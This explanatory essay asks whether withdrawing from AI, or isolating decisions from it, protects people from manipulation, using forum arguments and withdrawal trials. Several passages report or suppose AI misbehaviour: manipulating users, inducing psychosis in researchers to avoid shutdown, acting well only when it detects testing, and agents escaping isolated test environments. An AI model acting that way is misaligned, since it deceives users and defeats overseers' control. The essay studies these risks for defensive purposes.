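One forum writer's grandparents publicly committed themselves to not buying a time-share. A company offered them a free holiday if they spent a few hours alone with a salesman, and they bought one. The writer draws a general argument from this:

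1. The longer someone argues with a skilled talker, the more likely the talker is to influence what she does.
2. AI systems will soon be more persuasive than any human.
3. Nobody can guarantee that an AI system means its users well.
4. People should therefore spend as little time as possible talking to AI systems.

The second premise is partly true, because AI systems can already out-argue skilled humans in writing. They can also keep talking for longer. Burtell and Woodside (2023) note in *Artificial Influence* that AI systems never tire, and cite an in-house study of Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot optimised for long conversations, whose sessions averaged 23 turns, compared with nine when people text each other.

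In *Dialogue*, Gabriel Alfour and Davidad, who works on AI safety, discuss a version of the argument that requires no bad intentions. Alfour thinks people's minds adapt to whatever they spend time with, and that neither intelligence nor temperament protects them. In a later comment, he gives the example of someone who sees B follow A a thousand times and comes to expect B after A, however detached she feels. Davidad agrees that people change but says models adapt to their users much faster than users adapt to models. Neither offers measurements, so these claims are conjecture.

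Research on repetition gives the argument mixed support. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* reports that people's liking for something peaks after they have seen it 10 to 20 times and then declines. Agreement with a repeated persuasive message also rises and then falls. But repeated false statements seem truer even to people who know the right answer, and some of that effect remains a month later. These studies mostly used fixed messages, so they reveal little about a system that can vary its approach. According to the review, extreme persuasion of individuals is unlikely to be a serious threat for now, but long-term influence from AI companions needs research.

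#### Systems that forget

Some sceptics reply that a chatbot with no memory of earlier chats can't carry out a long campaign against one person, but memory is a setting that the company can change. A comment on *You can get LLMs to say almost anything you want* explains that a model with memory can keep the same frame across many conversations, so a user who is losing touch with reality can't escape it by opening a new chat.

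Alfour's version applies even if the system starts each chat afresh, because the user remembers the earlier ones. If a model's answers about her marriage lean slightly in the same direction every time, the effect on her could build up.

#### A narrow range of scenarios

The time-share post also suggests that a hostile AI might try to induce psychosis in AI researchers, because they could shut it down. One reader objected that this requires an AI able to attack people through conversation but not in any other way, and that such a stage would not last long. The writer already concedes that nothing would protect people from a full superintelligence, and intends the advice for a world in which AI improves slowly enough for precautions to matter.

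The objection is a good one against the idea of a plot, but it is much weaker against everyday influence, because a company that profits from longer conversations already has a motive, and Alfour's argument doesn't require one.

### Data and sensors

A more sweeping forum argument covers social media as well as chatbots:

1. Platforms record how millions of people react to what they see, down to how fast they scroll.
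2. With enough data, software can find out what influences a person by first trying it on people like her.
3. Webcams, microphones and other sensors reveal reactions that people can't control.
4. People should therefore avoid feeds and sensors as far as they can.

The writer recommends covering webcams, reading printed books and keeping smart devices out of the bedroom. They also claim that governments and technology companies have probably been able to steer people's thinking this way for years. That claim is conjecture and hard to test. The writer argues that the technology would have to stay secret and that a world with it would look much like ours, so how the world looks is not evidence that the technology exists.

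Cambridge Analytica famously said it could target voters by their psychological profiles, but *Reviewing the evidence* reports that the company later admitted it had not used such profiles in Donald Trump's campaign.

Ginis and Klein make a more moderate case in the Belgian newspaper *De Standaard*. An algorithm that learns from billions of interactions can discover which fears and desires hold people's attention, without anyone intending an attack. That is enough to justify precautions that take little effort or money. Covering a camera, for example, may be worth doing even if the argument is probably wrong.

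### The last to know

People can see what a billboard or a used-car salesman wants and can walk away, as Lachman (2026) points out in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*. A chatbot's sales pitch may be invisible and come in a voice like a trusted friend's. Ginis and Klein add that people notice when money disappears, but when a belief shifts they usually construct a justification afterwards. The victims are often the last to realise. This suggests an argument for withdrawal:

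1. People defend themselves against manipulation when they notice it.
2. Skilful manipulation leaves its target feeling that she changed her own mind.
3. So not feeling manipulated is poor evidence of not being manipulated.
4. A defence that begins when she notices will begin too late, so she has to decide beforehand to stay away.

The third premise is easy to illustrate with invented figures. Suppose that an AI system has manipulated 10% of its users, and that 80% of them feel fine, compared with 95% of the other users. For a user who feels fine,

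$$P(\text{manipulated} \mid \text{feels fine}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 0.086$$

Feeling fine lowers her risk only from 10% to about 8.6%.

Davidad's own experience shows how hard such cases are to judge. He believes that recent models have grasped what it means to be good, and says talking to models restored his confidence that goodness has a structure they could discover. He acknowledges that this should make some people very suspicious. The models may have taught him something true or misled him, and his confidence alone can't settle which.

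According to a comment on *I can't tell if my ideas are good anymore*, the moderators of the forum LessWrong hear from about 20 people a day who say they are finding important patterns together with AI, usually ones that make little sense. The commenter advises people in this position to get some distance from language models rather than set them to be more critical. That seems sensible, since someone who can't judge her own ideas will struggle to judge whether the new settings have helped.

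#### Does this argument prove too much?

If feeling fine is such weak evidence, a person who withdraws can't use her own experience to judge when it is safe to return. By the same reasoning, she should also avoid newspapers, churches and old friends. She also can't rule out that a forum manipulated her into withdrawing.

But other people may notice an influence that its target can't. An experiment that randomly assigns some people to talk to an AI can detect a change of opinion that no participant noticed. The argument therefore supports outside measurement at least as strongly as it supports withdrawal. Ginis and Klein don't take the fourth step. They want a shared register of manipulation techniques and tests of a model's persuasive power before release, and they advise people to track changes in their own beliefs.

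Research on these effects is still ad hoc and fragmented, according to the 2026 paper *Position*, which urges AI developers to make protecting human thought a priority. Someone who has to decide now whether to cut off contact with networked AI can't wait for better research.

She can rely on other people, however. *Reviewing the evidence* describes experiments in which a group unanimously gave a wrong answer, and about a third of participants' answers matched it. When one other person dissented, this fell to between 5% and 10%. Davidad and Alfour's dialogue includes a proposal that some people should refuse to engage with language models, as a hedge in case the models mislead everyone else. This would help to supply such dissenters, who would protect others as well as themselves, and it is much less demanding than having everyone abstain.

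### When every safeguard leaks

Burtell and Woodside work through the alternatives to isolation and find a weakness in each:

1. Almost anything can persuade, so a ban on persuasive AI would either cover a large part of all AI or leave large loopholes.
2. People can be persuaded by an AI system even when they know what it is.
3. Nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably truthful, and true statements can also mislead.
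4. Advertising law tolerates obvious exaggeration, which people may believe when it comes from a trusted assistant.
5. Developers release models openly, and thieves can copy the rest.
6. So no single safeguard is airtight.

The experiments on AI labels have since supported the second premise. Burtell and Woodside conclude that individuals and governments must take active steps, but don't recommend withdrawal. Withdrawal follows from their conclusion only if too much harm would get through even when people used all the safeguards together.

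The case for cutting off contact with networked AI is much stronger if a capable system can defeat all the other safeguards in the same way. Suppose four safeguards each stop half of all attempts at manipulation. If they fail independently, about 6% of attempts (0.5⁴) get through, but if the same attempts beat all four, half get through.

Isolation doesn't protect people completely either. Someone who avoids chatbots will still see films, products and news that software chose for her, and persuasion can take many forms. Burtell and Woodside give the example of the Thai government, which supports Thai restaurants abroad in the hope of improving opinions of Thailand.

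In 2023, Burtell and Woodside expected AI persuasion to become more dangerous as systems grew more capable, and they worried about systems that could persuade better than 99% of people. They counted the lack of a body and of natural speech patterns among AI's weaknesses as a persuader. Voice clones and deepfakes have since partly overcome those weaknesses.

#### Isolating decisions and systems

An institution can isolate a decision from AI without asking anyone to give up using it. A company board might leave phones and laptops outside while it discusses and votes on a takeover, so that no AI system could influence its members during the meeting. They could still use AI for everything else. But Burtell and Woodside warn that people's beliefs could become highly correlated with those of machines. If every board member had asked the same model about the takeover the night before, their judgements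 would be less independent than they seemed.

The proposal in their paper closest to isolating AI systems themselves is to let only a few trusted governments or companies run the most powerful ones. They doubt that countries would trust each other with such systems, and national rules would do little about systems that reach people from abroad. An air gap would make a system harder to steal over a network and keep it from contacting the public. It would not protect the operators, and Blair mentions the old worry that a system might persuade them to let it out.

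### Limits instead of abstention

Limited contact is meant to keep most of the benefits. Blair lists five safeguards for people who continue to use language models, and a weakness of each.

| Safeguard | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Talk to a small, trusted model before an untrusted one | This suits only simple work, and the trusted model is not secure either |
| Predict how the conversation might change your mind, and re-examine any other change | The AI can steer you within the range you predicted, or talk you out of the commitment |
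| Prefer actions that are cheap to reverse | Sometimes the best action is irreversible |
| Make the model justify its claims in detail | You never see what would have happened on the path you did not take |
| Compare models from different developers | They may all deceive you in the same way, or you may believe whichever argues best |

The third safeguard protects people only if they reverse their decisions, but *Reviewing the evidence* cites research in which about 1% of customers used a legal right to cancel a purchase.

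Carrigan's *How to reduce your use of LLMs* (2026) offers more everyday advice. He suggests that people first check how often they use language models and what for, then remove the apps from their phones, which are always at hand and make it harder to write thoughtfully. He also recommends keeping one conversation per project, because the model's answers improve as it has more context. This conflicts with the advice to keep sessions short, since the context that helps a model edit a book could also help it influence the writer.

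Some forum users would accept only text, so that a humanlike voice or face can't affect them. Another idea is to have a weaker model rephrase everything the stronger one writes. Blair doubts this would stop a system determined to convey a message, because a paraphrase either preserves the message or loses information the user may have wanted.

Most of these limits are cognitive defences, because the user has to remember and obey them while the conversation is going well. A timer that someone else controls, or a phone without the app, requires less self-control.

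### Three possible futures

How much caution makes sense depends on what AI companies do next. *abramdemski's Shortform* sketches three trajectories. In the most hopeful, people whom AI has not yet "brainwashed" have basically escaped the danger. In the second, competing companies take about as much risk as they can without a public backlash, and users face ever more persuasive systems. In the third, newer models seem less likely to induce psychosis, but only because they have become better at guessing when someone is testing or watching them.

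All three are conjecture, but they call for different behaviour. Someone who expects the first can keep using AI with ordinary care. Someone who expects the second has more reason to stop using it each time a new model comes out. Someone who expects the third can't rely much on a model's good results in safety tests, and would need evidence of how it treats users when it doesn't detect signs of a test.

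## Does isolation work, and what does it cost?

Researchers have tested part of the case for withdrawal by paying some people to withdraw and comparing them with others, several times with social media and, in 2026, with AI assistants. These trials show what changes when people leave and how many stay away. None measured whether people became harder to manipulate, which is the benefit that matters most to advocates of isolation.

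### Paying people to leave social media

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). Those who left spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, became less polarised and felt slightly better.

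Academics and Facebook's owner, Meta, later ran a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They randomly chose 27% of each group and offered them $150 to stay away for six weeks. The others got $25 to stay away for one week. Because everyone left for at least a week, the groups differed only in how long they stayed away and how much they earned. This made it less likely that dropout rates would differ between the groups, or that people would give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

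Leaving Facebook lowered people's knowledge of recent news by about 0.10 standard deviations. For comparison, graduates scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than non-graduates. People who left were less likely to believe three false stories, including one that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. But their overall improvement at telling true claims from false ones was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Political polarisation, turnout and trust in the election hardly changed.

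A trial in Brazil had a similar result. In *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds*, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues reduced people's use of WhatsApp in the weeks before a presidential election. Participants saw fewer false rumours, but their beliefs and political polarisation changed little.

Most people in the American experiment went back to using the platforms. In the weeks when only the six-week group was still being paid, 15% to 20% of that group used the platform on a given day, compared with about 90% before the experiment. From their return until the end of December, nearly two months after the payments stopped, they spent 23% less time on Facebook and 15% less on Instagram than the control group.

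#### How far this carries over to AI

These trials give little reason to expect that a few weeks of abstinence will change what people believe. Someone who leaves Facebook still hears about the election from television, friends and other apps. Likewise, someone who gives up a chatbot will still hear many of the same opinions elsewhere.

Giving up a chatbot could also have larger or smaller effects than leaving social media. A feed mostly shows what other people have posted, so leaving it cuts off some human contact, while someone who gives up a chatbot may ask a human instead. Volunteers may be unusual too, since Meta sent Facebook users 10.6 million invitations to get its final sample, or more than 500 for each participant.

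Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out a more basic limit. These trials measure what happens when one person quits for a few weeks while her friends stay, but the public debate is mostly about the effects of nearly everyone using a technology for years. A teenager who has never had an account can still be harmed if her friends arrange everything online and leave her out. Someone who quits may also keep a habit she formed on the platform, such as comparing herself with others.

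The same problem affects trials of AI. If one pupil gives up chatbots, her classmates still use them and her teacher may still write lessons with them. Researchers could instead randomly assign whole schools. Felton suggests this design, called a cluster-randomised trial, for generative AI. It would show what happens when a pupil and the people around her stop together.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

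*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of abstaining from AI. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Half gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the other half for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

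The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the trial ended. The two-week group also met more people in person and felt better supported. Mood and wider psychological well-being did not change significantly.

Few of these people used ChatGPT mainly for company. About 84% used it mainly for productivity, though about four in five had used AI for social purposes at least sometimes. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI displaces small exchanges between people, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. Some participants described returning to such exchanges, but only 7.7% of the written answers mentioned asking people for something they would otherwise have asked an AI. Another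 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives.

The effect on loneliness is small, and the evidence for it is moderate. About 86% of the two-week group finished the trial, compared with 74% of the one-day group, who had much less money at stake. If the people who dropped out of the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of abstaining. The researchers corrected for differences they could observe and got similar results. They also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial probably missed those who depend on it most.

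| Trial | Time away | Change in mood or well-being (standard deviations) | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 4 weeks | +0.09 | About a fifth lower |
| Facebook, 2020 | 6 weeks, compared with 1 | +0.06 | 23% less time |
| Instagram, 2020 | 6 weeks, compared with 1 | +0.04, not significant after adjustment | 15% less time |
| AI assistants, 2026 | 14 days, compared with 1 | No significant change | Lower by participants' own account; no significant difference in usage data |

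Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report the 2020 figures for mood in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. They compare those figures with an average improvement of 0.27 from psychological interventions. They also found that people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other phone apps, so what people do instead may matter as much as what they give up.

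The AI trial did not measure persuasion, flattery or fraud. A test of isolation as a defence would have to measure whether people who abstained from AI drifted less towards the opinions a particular model expresses, or whether they made better decisions. It would also need people who talk to the same system repeatedly, because the effect of one persuasive conversation mostly fades within months.

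### What crosses an air gap

An air gap blocks remote attacks on a computer and keeps any AI system running on it from contacting the public. But the computer is of little use unless people can move things in and out, so staff bring in updates and data, engineers connect laptops to make repairs, and someone carries the results away.

Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. It could spread on USB drives. In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed 17 sets of malicious software built to cross air gaps and found that all of them used USB drives. People make such attacks easier by using drives they find. Researchers left 297 drives around the University of Illinois and reported in 2016 that finders had opened files on at least 45% of them.

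Even a small risk for each transfer adds up. Suppose that staff bring data into an isolated system once a week, and that each transfer has a 0.5% chance of carrying something harmful. The chance that this happens at least once in a year is

$$1 - 0.995^{52} \approx 0.23$$

Making one transfer a month instead would lower it to about 6%. The figures are invented, but they show why operators of isolated systems limit and inspect transfers rather than relying only on having no network connection.

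AI systems add the possibility that the isolated software itself will try to get out. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that AI agents left its own supposedly isolated test environments in 2026.

A private user can create a small air gap by running a freely available model on an offline computer. The model's maker then can't read her conversations or change how the model behaves. The model may still flatter her, though, because it learned to do that before she downloaded it.

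### Moving a decision offline

Institutions often isolate one step of a process instead of a whole person or machine. The step might be recording a vote, writing an exam answer or showing that a job applicant is a real person.

#### Paper ballots

With a paper ballot, software can't alter the record of a vote without leaving evidence. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, estimated that about 98% of votes in the 2024 US election would have a paper record. These records help only if someone checks them. After the 2020 election, officials in Georgia counted about five million ballots by hand, confirming the winner and finding several thousand ballots that counties had missed.

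This protects the count, but a campaign of fifty false accounts can still influence a voter before she enters the polling station. If she votes by post, she can have a chatbot open while she fills in the ballot.

#### Supervised examinations

Exams provide the clearest evidence that an offline check can replace one that has failed. Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading submitted AI-written answers for 33 invented students to unsupervised online psychology exams. They reported in 2024 that 94% of the submissions went undetected and that the AI-written answers usually got higher marks than real students' work. An exam room avoids this problem because the examiner doesn't have to judge who wrote the answers, and the invigilator only has to keep out phones and other devices.

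Several institutions have gone back to in-person exams. ACCA, a global association of accountants, announced in December 2025 that it would end most remote exams from March 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that sales of "blue books", the booklets American students use for handwritten exams, had risen by 80% over two academic years at the University of California, Berkeley. The rise in sales shows that teachers have changed their methods, but it doesn't measure the effect on cheating.

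About 13 million students took China's national university entrance exam in June 2025. To isolate them from AI help during the exam, several Chinese AI companies turned off, for all users, the feature that lets chatbots answer questions from photographs. This inconvenienced everyone else who used the feature, but it was tolerable because it lasted only a few days.

#### Interviews and identity checks

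Employers have begun to meet applicants face to face again. Google's chief executive said in 2025 that the company would hold at least one interview round in person. In a Gartner survey of 3,000 job candidates published that year, 6% admitted to interview fraud, either posing as someone else or having someone pose as them. The true figure may be higher, since people have reasons not to admit it.

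Video interviews can prove little about a person's identity. In 2024, the American security company KnowBe4 interviewed a software engineer four times by video, checked his background and hired him. He was a North Korean using a stolen American identity and an AI-altered photograph. The company noticed only when his new work computer began loading malicious software.

Requiring him to come to the office would probably have stopped him, but an impostor can also send someone else. In November 2025 the US Justice Department described two Americans who had taken employers' drug tests in person for foreign workers who were using their identities. The applicant therefore has to meet their future colleagues, so that those colleagues notice if somebody different starts the job. No employer seems to have published how many impostors it has caught through in-person interviews.

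Public offices deal with far more people, so requiring visits in person is a much bigger burden. In March 2025 the US Social Security Administration announced that people who couldn't prove their identity online would have to visit an office instead of phoning. According to an internal memo, this would bring in 75,000 to 85,000 more visitors a week. After protests, the agency dropped the requirement for people claiming benefits by phone and used software to look for suspicious claims. Early checks of more than 110,000 phone claims found only two that were probably fraudulent, according to Nextgov/FCW, a news site on government technology. The software may have missed some, but the visits would seem worthwhile only if it had missed a great many.

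### How AI reaches people who avoid it

#### Through friends and newspapers

People who never use chatbots still read what chatbots write. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) surveyed 647 Americans in November 2024 about their use of generative AI. In the previous two weeks, 45.7% had used it to write or edit a message to someone else. They had done so on 2.25 days on average, so about one in six of them did so on a typical day.

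AI-generated text also reaches people through the news. In 2025 Jenna Russell and colleagues ran the Pangram detector on 186,000 articles from about 1,500 American newspapers. It classified roughly 9% as wholly or partly AI-generated, and newspapers seldom told readers that AI had been used.

This second-hand exposure is probably weaker than talking to an AI system, but it can add up if several people who seem independent pass on the same model's slant to someone who avoids AI. She could ask her friends whether they used AI for something important, but she can't ask everyone whose writing she reads.

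#### Through what is already public

Withdrawing doesn't remove data that is already public. In 2023, Microsoft researchers reported that their VALL-E system could imitate a voice from a three-second sample. The clerk's director has hours of talks online, so keeping new recordings private would hardly slow down a fraudster who wants to clone his voice.

The same is probably true of data about someone's opinions and habits. A person's first thousand posts reveal much more about them than the next thousand, so someone who has posted for ten years has already revealed most of what she could have kept private. But people change jobs, friends and views, and old data becomes less useful for manipulating them. Privacy should therefore protect her more the longer she maintains it, though this is an inference, not a measured effect.

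#### Through the telephone

Impostors can use AI to deceive people who don't use it themselves. A Pew survey in early 2025 found that only 10% of Americans aged 65 or over had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 58% of adults under 30. Yet older people accounted for about 39% of the losses reported in FBI complaints that mentioned AI. These figures provide no evidence that avoiding chatbots protects people from fraud, though they don't show whether the victims used chatbots.

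She could also refuse contact from strangers. About eight in ten Americans told Pew in 2020 that they don't generally answer calls from unknown numbers. This blocks some fraudsters, but also hospitals, schools and relatives who have borrowed a phone. Voicemail reduces this problem because she can call back on a number she has looked up.

### What people give up

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten frequent users of language models in South Korea were asked to work without them for four days and keep a diary. Some put tasks off until they could use AI again, or dropped them. Others accepted lower standards; one sent a professor emails in imperfect English. Looking things up took longer than participants expected, and one worked overtime.

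Participants also gained a better understanding of their work when they had reasoned it through themselves, and felt that the result was more their own. A study of ten people over four days can't show how common either experience is. But it does suggest caution about the larger trial's reassuring finding that people who gave up AI worked no longer than the others. Those people may have got less done in the same time, which Zhao and colleagues did not measure.

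Asking people for help also has drawbacks. Some of the Korean participants worried about burdening others, and one feared looking like a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who asks questions he could easily have looked up. Others found the people they asked more helpful than AI. Someone who gives up AI alone can usually find a person to ask. If everyone in an office gave it up at once, the colleagues with the answers might be interrupted for much of the day, or they might enjoy the company. A trial in which people abstain individually can't show which would happen.

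Giving up AI could make people more or less lonely. The American trial suggests that ordinary users may become slightly less lonely without it, but provides little evidence about people who have a companion app and few human contacts. A housebound man who gives up his chatbot can't simply meet more people in person. He would need a plan to replace those conversations before deciding to end them.

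Offline rules also exclude people, often those with the fewest alternatives. A handwritten exam is harder for a student with dyslexia or a tremor. A blind voter can't mark an ordinary paper ballot privately, which is why American law requires accessible voting equipment at polling places in federal elections. An interview in another city burdens a carer or a poor applicant more than the employer. Institutions can reduce this exclusion by paying for travel, sending staff to people's homes or using local offices, but every exception needs its own identity check, or impostors will ask for the exception.

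### When isolation pays

An institution can compare the cost of taking a decision offline with the loss it expects to prevent. Isolation is worth it when

$$q \times s \times L > c$$

where q is the chance that someone is using AI to deceive the people deciding, s is the share of such attempts that the offline step stops, L is the loss that nobody could reverse afterwards, and c is the cost of the step, including the cost to honest people.

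Suppose one finalist in 500 for a job is an impostor, meeting the finalists exposes 90% of impostors, and each meeting costs $1,000. If the job gives access to customers' accounts and an impostor could cause a permanent loss of $1 million, each meeting prevents an expected loss of $1,800, so it is worth the cost. If the loss would be $50,000, each meeting prevents an expected loss of only $90, and the employer would do better to hire without a meeting and limit what new employees can access.

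When deception is rare and the decision is routine, requiring people to appear in person can cost more than it saves. The Social Security figures show two probable frauds in 110,000 claims, or one in 55,000. If a visit cost each claimant $20 in time and travel and exposed every fraud, the visits would cost $1.1 million per fraud exposed. Few fraudulent claims could cause a permanent loss that large, because the agency can stop paying a benefit when it discovers the fraud.

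Isolation therefore suits decisions that are rare, high-stakes and hard to reverse, such as certifying an election, selling a company or giving someone control of a critical system. It is a poor fit for everyday decisions, because the burden recurs each time and most mistakes can be fixed.

A person can apply the same rule without giving up AI. Before she changes her will, sells her house or cuts off a relative, she could stop consulting the chatbot about the decision for a week and talk it over face to face with someone who knows her. Nobody has tested whether this leads to better decisions, but she would lose only a week's help with one question.
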